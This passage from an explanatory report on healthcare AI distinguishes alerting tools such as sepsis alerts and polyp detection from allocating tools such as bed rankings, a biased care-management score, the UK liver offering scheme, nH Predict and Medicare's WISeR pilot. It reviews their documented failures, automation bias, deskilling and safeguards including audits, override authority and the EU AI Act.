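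*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models this competition in a hospital system called NYP. NYP was considering a plan to put patients on a watch list when their risk scores passed a threshold. A physician assistant would monitor the list but could see only a limited number of patients per shift. Newly flagged patients would compete for the assistant's time with patients already receiving treatment, on a first-come, first-served basis.

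Suppose the hospital with 100 patients works this way, and the assistant can check only 12 of the 20 flagged patients. If the order of the alerts is unrelated to need, the assistant reaches, on average, 4.2 of the seven who will deteriorate. Ward staff have to catch the other 2.8 and the three without a flag. If they catch 60% of these patients, they miss 2.3, almost twice as many as when someone could check every alert.

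Lowering the threshold could make this worse. If the model flags 40 patients, including nine of the 10 who will deteriorate, the assistant's 12 checks reach only 2.7 of those nine. Ward staff then miss 2.9 patients, even though the model has become more sensitive. Sorting the watch list by risk could help, but it would turn the alert into a ranking.

Short staffing thus makes an alerting tool more like an allocating one, but a difference remains. Ward staff are still caring for a flagged patient whom the assistant never reaches, and they may notice the problem themselves. Under the binding rule, a patient doesn't get a bed just because staff notice the problem.

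CADe is close to a pure alert, because the doctor can look at every box it draws while examining the patient. But it also leads to extra repeat colonoscopies, which can affect other patients later by taking up appointments that may be scarce.

A recommendation can also become an allocation if nobody overrides it. One way to tell is to consider what happens if the clinician does nothing. A polyp flagged by CADe stays in place unless the clinician acts. But if a bed ranking takes effect unless someone objects, the top-ranked patient gets the bed by default, even though the hospital may describe the ranking as advice.

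Clinicians may not object to an AI recommendation even when they can. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns that clinicians may follow a recommendation because it seems more objective or easier to defend than their own judgement, even when their judgement is better. According to the paper, this temptation is likely to be stronger among less experienced clinicians and under time pressure.

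Unclear responsibility could add to that pressure. An emergency doctor interviewed for *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* asked whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer would answer for a bad outcome. A doctor who accepts a ranking can attribute the decision to the software, but overriding it is visibly the doctor's own choice.

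Staff may seldom override a ranking because it is nearly always right, so a low override rate doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking. In the example, however, 13 of the 20 beds go to patients who don't need them. Staff who could change that allocation but never did would be either missing the errors or choosing not to act on them. To tell whether staff rarely override a ranking because it is good or because they leave its errors uncorrected, a hospital needs to know how often they should have overridden it as well as how often they did.

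*How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* probably draws the closest published distinction to the one between alerting and allocating. Clinical models predict things like sepsis or the progress of kidney disease. Administrative models predict things like staffing needs and missed appointments, often to cut costs or direct resources. According to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is most likely to regulate models at the clinical, high-risk end.

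The distinction between clinical and administrative models is based on their subject, so it doesn't always match how they affect patients. A program that ranks people for a donor liver is clinical, but it allocates a scarce organ. A prediction that someone will miss an appointment is administrative, but it can affect whether they get care.

Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure Healthcare AI Is Useful?* uses missed appointments to show why the response to a prediction matters. If a patient is likely to miss an appointment, a clinic could offer transport or book a second patient into the same slot. Even if the predictions are equally accurate for every racial and ethnic group, the choice of response may affect the groups differently. Transport makes it easier for the patient to attend. Double-booking protects the clinic's schedule, but a patient who does come may have to wait or share the appointment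 time. A clinic can choose either response without changing the software, so testing the model alone can't show which one it has chosen.

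## What has gone wrong with alerting and allocating tools in practice?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses said they were getting too many. By contrast, much of what is known about failures of allocating tools comes from researchers, journalists and campaigners who obtained data or documents that frontline staff didn't have.

### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

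The Michigan alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A doctor or nurse then decides whether the patient has sepsis. They can dismiss the alert, and can also treat a patient who never triggered one.

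In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but the AUC doesn't measure that.

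The number of alerts and missed cases gives a better idea of what staff experienced. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of patients, according to MedCity News, and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary. In round numbers, it flagged 7,000 stays, including 900 of the 2,700 with sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would have had no warning of the other 1,800 cases.

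Epic's figures were better partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals, though he said its analysis wasn't wrong.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order adds little. The commentary gives the model's performance as 87% overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. It describes these figures as percentages of cases, but they are probably AUCs. If so, the model did little better than chance before staff had begun to act.

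A sepsis alert that depends on clinicians' suspicions would be a serious problem in a hospital where staff had lost skill. If they became slower to suspect sepsis, they would order antibiotics later, and the alert's score would rise later too, so it couldn't fully make up for the lost skill.

The nurses' complaints came before the published evaluation. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but it also filled hospitals with very sick people, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm an understaffed ward.

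### Did the revised model work better?

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites.

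False alarms remained common, largely because sepsis is rare. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Of every 1,000 Michigan visits, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of those. It also flagged 163 (17%) of the other 959. So only 25 of the 188 flagged visits (13%) involved sepsis. At the other three sites, between 20% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

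These figures count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores, and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis starting within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced this number considerably, but most remaining alerts were still false.

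*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 evaluation of the second version, found a similar contrast. The AUC was 0.86 for whole hospital stays and 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital choosing a threshold needs both AUC figures, because the first describes how well the model sorts patients and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

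Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model saved lives. Their study also does not show whether staff had become better or worse at recognising sepsis, because all four health systems were using the original model's alerts before the study began. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a case and nobody treated it, the study would not have counted it as a miss.

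Many hospitals have been slow to replace the original model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A sepsis alert that staff answered

Staff responded better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals, where it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Staff evaluated 89% of all alerts, including 73% of all alerts within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, the October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic alerts in 2023.

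The TREWS developers had listened to clinicians, and the deployed version raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This probably reduced false alarms but may also have delayed some warnings. According to the commentary, this cooperation with clinicians was a major reason for the better results, though differences in training data, the definition of sepsis and support from the hospitals may also have contributed.

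In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported that patients with sepsis were less likely to die when staff responded promptly to a TREWS alert. The study compared prompt responses with slower ones but did not assign them at random, although the commentary calls it a trial. Staff on a quiet ward might answer alerts faster and also give better care in general. Staff might also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

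Doctors and nurses using TREWS could reject an alert and had plenty of practice doing so, since they did not confirm sepsis in 62% of the alerts they evaluated. But the lower death rate doesn't show whether they would recognise sepsis as early if the alerts stopped.

### A score that mistook cost for need

American health systems and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

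The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked whether the patients would benefit from the programme. Doctors could therefore use their judgement in this middle range, but nothing prompted them to consider patients with lower scores.

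The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospital used this to measure how much care the patient needed. But if a patient with diabetes can't get appointments, their care may cost little even though their illness is getting worse. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

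Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

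Doctors' reviews do not seem to have corrected much of the bias. Black patients made up 18.2% of the people in the programme, close to the simulation's starting figure of 17.7%, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same patients. The doctors may still have recognised who was sick, but a doctor who reviews a few of her own patients can't see that White patients with the same scores elsewhere in the hospital are healthier.

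The researchers found the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get for commercial software. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias and worked on a version that greatly reduced it. The main fix was to change what the algorithm predicted. Training doctors further to recognise complex illness would not have made the automatic threshold less biased.

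### A liver score that favours older patients

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a national score to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the scheme's aims as increasing the years of life gained from transplants and reducing deaths on the waiting list. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

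It estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one over the next five years:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{days alive with a transplant} - \text{days alive without one}.$$

Among patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, this formula predicted a larger benefit from transplant for older patients. Those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 1,599 days with a transplant and 263 days without one, a difference of 1,336 days. For those aged 25 to 49, the medians were 1,573 and 861 days, a difference of 712. Yet both groups had the same median score, 56, on the usual British measure of how severe liver disease is.

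The older patients therefore had about twice the calculated benefit, almost entirely because the model predicted that they would die sooner without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become extremely ill to reach such a score.

The five-year limit can put young patients at a disadvantage. If one patient would live for eight years after a transplant and another for 35, the formula counts five years for both. It can therefore rank an older patient ahead of a younger one who would gain far more life. Which years of life to count is partly a choice, like the ranking rules in the hospital-bed example, and a more accurate prediction of five-year survival would not settle it.

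The predictions may also be wrong. Researchers can't observe how long transplant recipients would have lived without a new liver, and patients who stayed on the waiting list may differ from recipients. Limited follow-up adds to the uncertainty.

Transplant centres can decline a liver for the patient the scheme names, which can protect that patient from an unsuitable organ. But a surgeon can't normally send the liver to someone else instead, such as a younger patient who seems to have a stronger claim. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports a median of two named-patient offers per donor, and as many as 18 for some donors.

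The liver scheme has also had a simpler software failure. When staff introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change entered the liver scheme by mistake. It altered the number of patients who appeared as named candidates for a liver, and staff removed it eight days later.

The organisation has changed the score since then. It updated the survival estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from part of the calculation, after discussion by a monitoring committee. The October 2025 review still describes a scheme that uses the benefit score.

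Doctors have kept some practice at choosing patients themselves, because the score mainly covers livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a transplant centre rather than to a named patient, and made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. Centres also had more freedom between March and July 2020, when the organisation let them consider an offered liver for any suitable patient because of the pandemic.

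### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the United States, UnitedHealth, a large insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate what care patients would need after leaving hospital, including time in rehabilitation. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The dispute is over whether the tool's predictions were in effect decisions about their care.

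The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that they allege the tool overrode doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the claim that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, but does not find that the claim is true.

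The company denies it. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care, and that staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

Internal targets could make such a guide hard to ignore. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by STAT, a health news organisation, which claimed that managers told clinical staff to aim to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff could hardly use their own judgement if managers applied that goal to every patient. If the goal was an average across many patients, they could extend some stays and shorten others, but would still be under pressure to match the predictions overall.

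The patient's own doctor could recommend a longer stay but couldn't make the insurer pay for it. So the doctor's skill in judging recovery offered limited protection if the insurer's staff followed the prediction. It is still unclear how often they did, or whether reviewers who had never seen the prediction would have approved more care for the patients in the lawsuit.

The court has allowed the case to continue, and in March 2026 it granted all or part of the families' requests for documents in six of seven categories. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action, which would let them also sue on behalf of other patients. The two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add another defence, according to *Plaintiffs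 Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare began its own experiment with AI reviews in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 medical services in six states, including some pain treatments. It uses prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve coverage before treatment. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. They began accepting requests on 5 January for treatments from 15 January onward, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

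CMS says that licensed clinicians finalise every denial and that doctors and patients can appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Clinicians at the companies therefore decide whether to reject the AI's assessment, and the doctor treating the patient has to persuade them.

Those companies have a financial reason to deny care, because they receive a share of the money the programme saves. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS's view is that this arrangement rewards accurate and timely decisions rather than denials, because CMS monitors the companies and can cut their payments or remove them.

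EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that give reason to doubt that the payment cuts are large enough to be a deterrent. Companies earn money from denials that survive an appeal, and low quality scores reduce the payment rate by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% of its rate could make up the money with about 11% more paid denials, since $0.90 \times 1.11 \approx 1$. Removal from the programme would be a stronger deterrent, if CMS were willing to use it.

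In the first three months, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests between them. One, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. EFF criticises the programme, but these figures come from CMS's own records. They don't show how many denials were wrong, since some requests may have been for treatments that patients didn't need.

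Delays are clearer evidence of failure. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office reported in April 2026 that the University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for a response, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections to relieve pain. Medical staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

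Another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until the missing functions were ready. The programme could therefore deny necessary care in one state and fail to stop wasteful care in another.

Early figures from Texas suggest that human review made a substantial difference. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that 62% of requests were approved when first submitted, rising to 84% after review by doctors at Cohere Health, the company responsible for Texas. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not gone through at first. They may have disagreed with the software or received missing paperwork, and either would be a useful check. But the figures don't show whether they judged the remaining 16 correctly.

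Approval rates in Medicare Advantage were higher, at more than 92% in 2024, including partial approvals. CMS expected some difference at the start of the pilot, and the mix of treatments also differs, so the comparison doesn't prove that WISeR's reviewers were too strict.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, opened a possible route to repealing the programme. Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress from Washington state, has co-sponsored a repeal bill, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

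### Did staff lose skill, or authority?

The research and records on these four allocating tools show how authority can move away from the person who knows the patient, even if that person's skill is unchanged. They provide no direct evidence of deskilling, because they do not measure whether staff became worse at setting priorities without the tools.

| Tool | What doctors treating the patient could do | What they could not do alone | Chance to practise the judgement |
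|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Review patients in the middle range | Change the automatic threshold | Limited for low-scoring patients, whom nobody asked them to review |
| UK liver score | Decline an organ for the named patient | Choose another patient for it under the normal rules | Continued for livers outside the scheme |
| nH Predict | Recommend more rehabilitation | Make the insurer pay | Continued for treating doctors, unknown for the insurer's staff |
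| WISeR | Request treatment and appeal | Approve Medicare payment | Continued for treating doctors, unknown for the companies' reviewers |

A loss of skill would be most worrying among the people with authority to overrule the tool. A WISeR reviewer who accepted the AI's assessment hundreds of times might get worse at judging unusual cases. A treating doctor would still have to decide what care to request, so she could keep her skill even if the WISeR experiment took away much of her influence.

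### What the allocating tools replaced

The failures do not show that decisions would be fairer without the tools. Before 2018, donated livers in Britain went first to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre then chose a patient by estimated need. A patient's chance of a transplant could depend on where they lived and who else was waiting at the same centre. Younger patients already waited longer then, according to agediscrimination.info, a campaigning website and a weaker source than the transplant records.

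The national score also brought benefits. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and the risk of dying became more equal across age groups, even as more livers went to older patients. Later results have been less consistent. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list in the years before the scheme, and that the share has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

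The care-management score was biased because people in the health system had already made unequal decisions about access and treatment. Replacing the score with doctors' referrals would not necessarily have removed that inequality, and the review by doctors seems to have done little to correct it. But because the algorithm applied one rule to thousands of patients, researchers could measure the rule's effect and test a different one once they had the data.

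There is also a case for prior authorisation, which means reviewing some treatments before Medicare pays for them. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, says that it can be effective. But the analysis also found that most spending on WISeR services went on skin substitutes, which are materials used to cover wounds, and that their rising prices explained much of the growth in spending. Prior authorisation can prevent unnecessary use, but it doesn't directly lower the price of approved treatments.

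Automation doesn't guarantee consistency either. Each WISeR company uses its own proprietary algorithm, so the same request could get different answers depending on which company handles the patient's state. Similarly, a patient's chance of getting a liver once depended on the local transplant centre.

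## Which safeguards suit each kind of tool?

Safeguards for alerting tools should give clinicians practice working without the tool and check that their unaided skill hasn't declined. Hospitals and insurers that use resource-allocating tools need ways to find wrong decisions, and people with the authority to reverse them.

There is little direct evidence for most of these safeguards. The arguments for them mainly rely on studies that researchers designed for another purpose.

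### Practising without the AI

A department can schedule some colonoscopies without CADe on fixed days, as in the ACCEPT trial. Fixed days are better than letting doctors choose, because doctors might switch the software off for patients they expect to be easy. The department also has to calculate the ADR for those examinations separately, because a rise in aided detection can hide a fall in unaided detection. Doing so requires a reliable log of when the software was on, which the Melbourne researchers lacked.

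It isn't clear that unaided sessions preserve skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, but their unaided detection still fell. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of aided and unaided examinations and showed no decline. Neither study included doctors who used CADe in every examination, so we can't tell from them whether the unaided sessions helped.

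Longer breaks from the AI may work better than single days without it if endoscopists need weeks to lose the habit of waiting for the software to draw a box around a suspected polyp, but none of the colonoscopy studies compared the two schedules.

Unaided sessions also disadvantage patients, because doctors miss some adenomas they would have found with CADe. Suppose a department does 6,000 colonoscopies a year and CADe raises ADR by eight points. If doctors do 600 of them unaided, they find adenomas in 48 fewer patients. To make up for that, the unaided sessions would have to improve doctors' skills enough to raise ADR in the other 5,400 examinations by about 0.9 points. If CADe adds only 2.2 points, as in Wenzhou, the difference is about 13 patients.

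A second screen might reduce this drawback. The German EndoMind trial showed that the software can run with its boxes hidden from the doctor. A nurse could watch the boxes on another monitor and speak up only when the doctor has moved past a marked spot. The department would need to record which polyps the doctor found before any prompt. But a doctor who knows that a nurse is watching may search less carefully, so this would not be quite the same as working alone.

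### Reading before the marks appear

A radiologist can read a mammogram unaided and record an opinion before displaying the AI's marks. This gives her practice on every image and gives the hospital a record of her unaided performance, and she can still correct a miss after seeing the marks.

Reading an image before seeing the tool's marks doesn't guarantee a full search. Du-Crow and colleagues found that participants searched less of the image when they expected marks afterwards.

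The method is harder to use in colonoscopy because the picture keeps moving. Developers could delay the box, but participants in the German eye-tracking experiment typically took about three seconds to react to a polyp without CADe. A much shorter delay would give the doctor little chance to find the polyp first, and with a longer one the polyp might leave the screen before the box appeared.

### Test clips with feedback

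Doctors can also practise on recorded clips, marking any polyps they see and then learning which ones they missed. They seldom get that feedback from real colonoscopies.

In PERFORMS, a United Kingdom breast screening scheme, readers regularly assess sets of difficult mammograms and compare their answers with those of experts and colleagues. Video clips would test endoscopists' recognition in a similar way without putting patients at risk, but they would not test how well endoscopists expose the bowel wall or how much effort they make in everyday practice. Regular practice with clips has also not yet been shown to prevent a decline in skill among doctors who use CADe.

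### Training without AI first

A training programme could require trainees to do a certain number of unaided colonoscopies before using CADe, so that they learn to search before software does part of the searching for them. However, the AI-trained doctors in Kraków did no worse than the others, and CADe raises trainees' detection by about seven points while it is on. Withholding it could therefore harm patients unless a supervisor catches what the trainee misses. The second screen would suit this well, because the supervisor could see the boxes and give the trainee time to find each polyp.

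ESGE, the European endoscopy society, considered when training with AI should begin but made no recommendation because there was too little evidence. Its curriculum does require doctors to have basic endoscopic skills before they use AI, but it doesn't define "basic" by a number of procedures. ESGE acknowledges that no study directly supports this requirement.

### The European curriculum

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Endoscopy*, 2026) presents six statements. Experts voted on them anonymously in February 2025, and all six reached the 80% agreement needed to pass in the first round.

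| Stage | Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Doctors who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | They need to understand basic AI concepts | 90% |
| Before adoption | Programmes should teach AI literacy, with practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Doctors should know about biases such as automation bias | 93% |
| Training | Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
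| Independent use | Departments should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after AI's introduction | 92% |

The votes show agreement among experts but don't show that the measures work. ESGE normally grades the evidence behind its recommendations, but here it had too few prospective studies to do so. Several of the experts, including Mori, had received fees or equipment from makers of endoscopy products.

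To reduce automation bias, Mori and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms, lowering the doctor's mental load, training doctors on the specific product and explaining its output more clearly. They also warn of the opposite problem, where a doctor who has seen the software make a mistake later ignores it when it is right. They found no established way to eliminate these biases, and no study of training designed to improve how doctors interact with AI.

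The statement on monitoring comes closest to a safeguard against deskilling. Mori and colleagues cite the Polish study as a reason for monitoring, and say that a department may consider withdrawing the AI if it sees unwanted effects. They add that a "washout period" without the software might be necessary to judge how it affects doctors' own ability.

But the statement doesn't require a separate figure for unaided ADR. A department that used CADe in every examination could comply by reporting a rise in ADR from 30% to 36%, and would never find out that its doctors' unaided ADR had fallen to 25%.

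### How many unaided colonoscopies would reveal a decline?

Suppose a department wants to detect a fall in unaided ADR from 28% to 22%, about the size of the Polish one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of colonoscopies it needs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.28 \times 0.72 + 0.22 \times 0.78\,]}{0.06^2} \approx 810.$$

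The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall. If the department knows its earlier rate precisely from years of records, it needs only about 420 new examinations.

The table shows how long this would take in a department of 20 doctors who each do 300 colonoscopies a year, if one colonoscopy in ten is unaided.

| Fall to detect | Unaided colonoscopies needed after AI arrives | One doctor (30 a year) | Department (600 a year) |
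|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, earlier rate measured in 810 examinations | 810 | 27 years | 16 months |
| 6 points, earlier rate known precisely | 420 | 14 years | 8 months |
| 3 points, earlier rate measured in 3,400 examinations | 3,400 | 113 years | Nearly 6 years |

A large department can detect a six-point fall in unaided ADR, but the measure is almost useless for monitoring one doctor. Test clips are more practical for individuals, because a doctor can assess 100 of them in a few sittings.

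The department can easily measure its rate before CADe arrives if it plans ahead. Every colonoscopy is unaided then, so 20 doctors would complete 810 in about seven weeks. Once doctors have used the software, the department can no longer measure that rate directly and has to rely on old records.

The comparison also needs each patient's age, sex and reason for examination, since a change in patients could look like a change in skill. Each doctor should do a similar share of the examinations in both periods, or the average could shift because of who did the work, as it did among the early-career doctors in Norway. Even a careful comparison could miss a serious decline in a few doctors if the others stayed the same.

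### Where the comparison with pilots fails

Airline pilots face a similar problem, because autopilots do much of the flying. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. Pilots also take regular tests in simulators, where instructors can make the automation fail without endangering anyone.

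Scheduling colonoscopies without AI is like having pilots practise flying manually, but it puts patients at greater risk than manual flying puts passengers. A pilot can choose a clear day, fly with a second pilot watching, and turn the autopilot back on if something goes wrong. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no warning, and the patient may develop cancer years later. Without that feedback, the endoscopist also learns less from the practice than a pilot, who can see at once when the aircraft has left its course.

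Flight simulators cover more of a pilot's job than video clips do of an endoscopist's. Flying by hand also doesn't necessarily preserve the skills that fade most, which in the study by Casner and colleagues were mental ones such as keeping track of the flight. A department should find out which skill its doctors are losing before it schedules practice.

Pilots and endoscopists also need the skill for different reasons. A pilot may have seconds to take over after a failure, while an endoscopist whose software stops can continue without it or postpone a routine examination. CADe also sometimes misses polyps without any sign of failure, which is a stronger reason for endoscopists to practise.

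### Checking what an allocating tool does

A hospital that buys a ranking tool should first check what the score predicts, then compare the score with a separate measure of what the hospital wants to know. The American care-management score predicted cost, and comparing it with a count of each patient's chronic illnesses would have revealed the mismatch between cost and need.

An audit by patient group then checks whether people from different groups with the same score are equally sick, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for Black and White patients. A hospital should repeat the audit after each software update, because an update can introduce an error, as the untested change to the liver scheme did. Audits of small groups may miss large differences, so several hospitals may have to combine their data.

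Auditors also need to look at people the tool didn't select. Suppose they choose 200 patients at random from 10,000 below the cut-off and find that none needed the service. The true share could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200), or 150 of the 10,000 patients.

Patients can challenge a decision more effectively if they know the reasons for it. Those reasons should include the rule used to make the decision as well as the data. A patient waiting for a liver might confirm that all her test results were correct without learning that the formula stops counting survival after five years.

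Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but many people never use them. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore changed about 10% of all denials. Because people appeal so few denials, a low number of successful appeals can't show that an insurer's decisions are sound. The high success rate also doesn't mean that most of the unappealed denials were wrong, since people may appeal the strongest cases.

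An appeal also has to be fast enough to help. A patient who needs a monitored bed can't wait for a committee, so a senior clinician on duty who can see every bed should have the authority to change the ranking. Patients on a transplant waiting list need a way to challenge the scoring rule itself before an organ becomes available.

When staff override a ranking, the hospital should record who overrode it, why, and what happened to the patients affected. It should also have clinicians review a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the ranking, without showing them the score. If the reviewers often disagree with the accepted rankings, staff are probably overriding too rarely. The hospital could also use these past cases to test how well the people authorized to override the tool can rank patients without it.

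### Why a human sign-off alone is weak

A rule that a person must approve each decision works only if that person has the relevant facts, recognises the error and then changes the outcome. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong recommendations. If the reviewer has the facts needed to spot 80 of the errors, recognises 60% of those and overrides the tool in half of the cases she recognises, she corrects

$$100 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 24.$$

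Training that raised her recognition of errors from 60% to 80% would increase the number she corrects to 32. If she overrode the tool every time she recognised an error, she would correct 48 without any increase in skill. These numbers are invented, but they show why the authority to override the tool can matter more than skill.

Some reviewers lack the facts they need, like the care-management doctors who saw only their own patients. Others may be under pressure not to act, as UnitedHealth's clinical staff allegedly were. Even reviewers with the skill to catch a wrong output can accept it, as experienced mammogram readers did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

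Human review can help. According to WISeR's early figures from Texas, it led to the approval of many requests that had not gone through at first. But a reviewer's signature alone doesn't show that they had the time, information or freedom to disagree.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can place a system in this category, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. The category also covers products that need an independent safety assessment under existing EU law. These include many medical devices, and CADe will usually qualify as one of them.

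Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

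Article 86 also gives people affected by certain Annex III decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role. A person refused a public healthcare service could use this right, but it doesn't cover tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

Annex III doesn't clearly cover every resource-allocating tool. Ranking patients for an organ or an ordinary ward bed is neither emergency triage nor a straightforward decision about eligibility. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission published draft guidelines in 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and these may settle some borderline cases.

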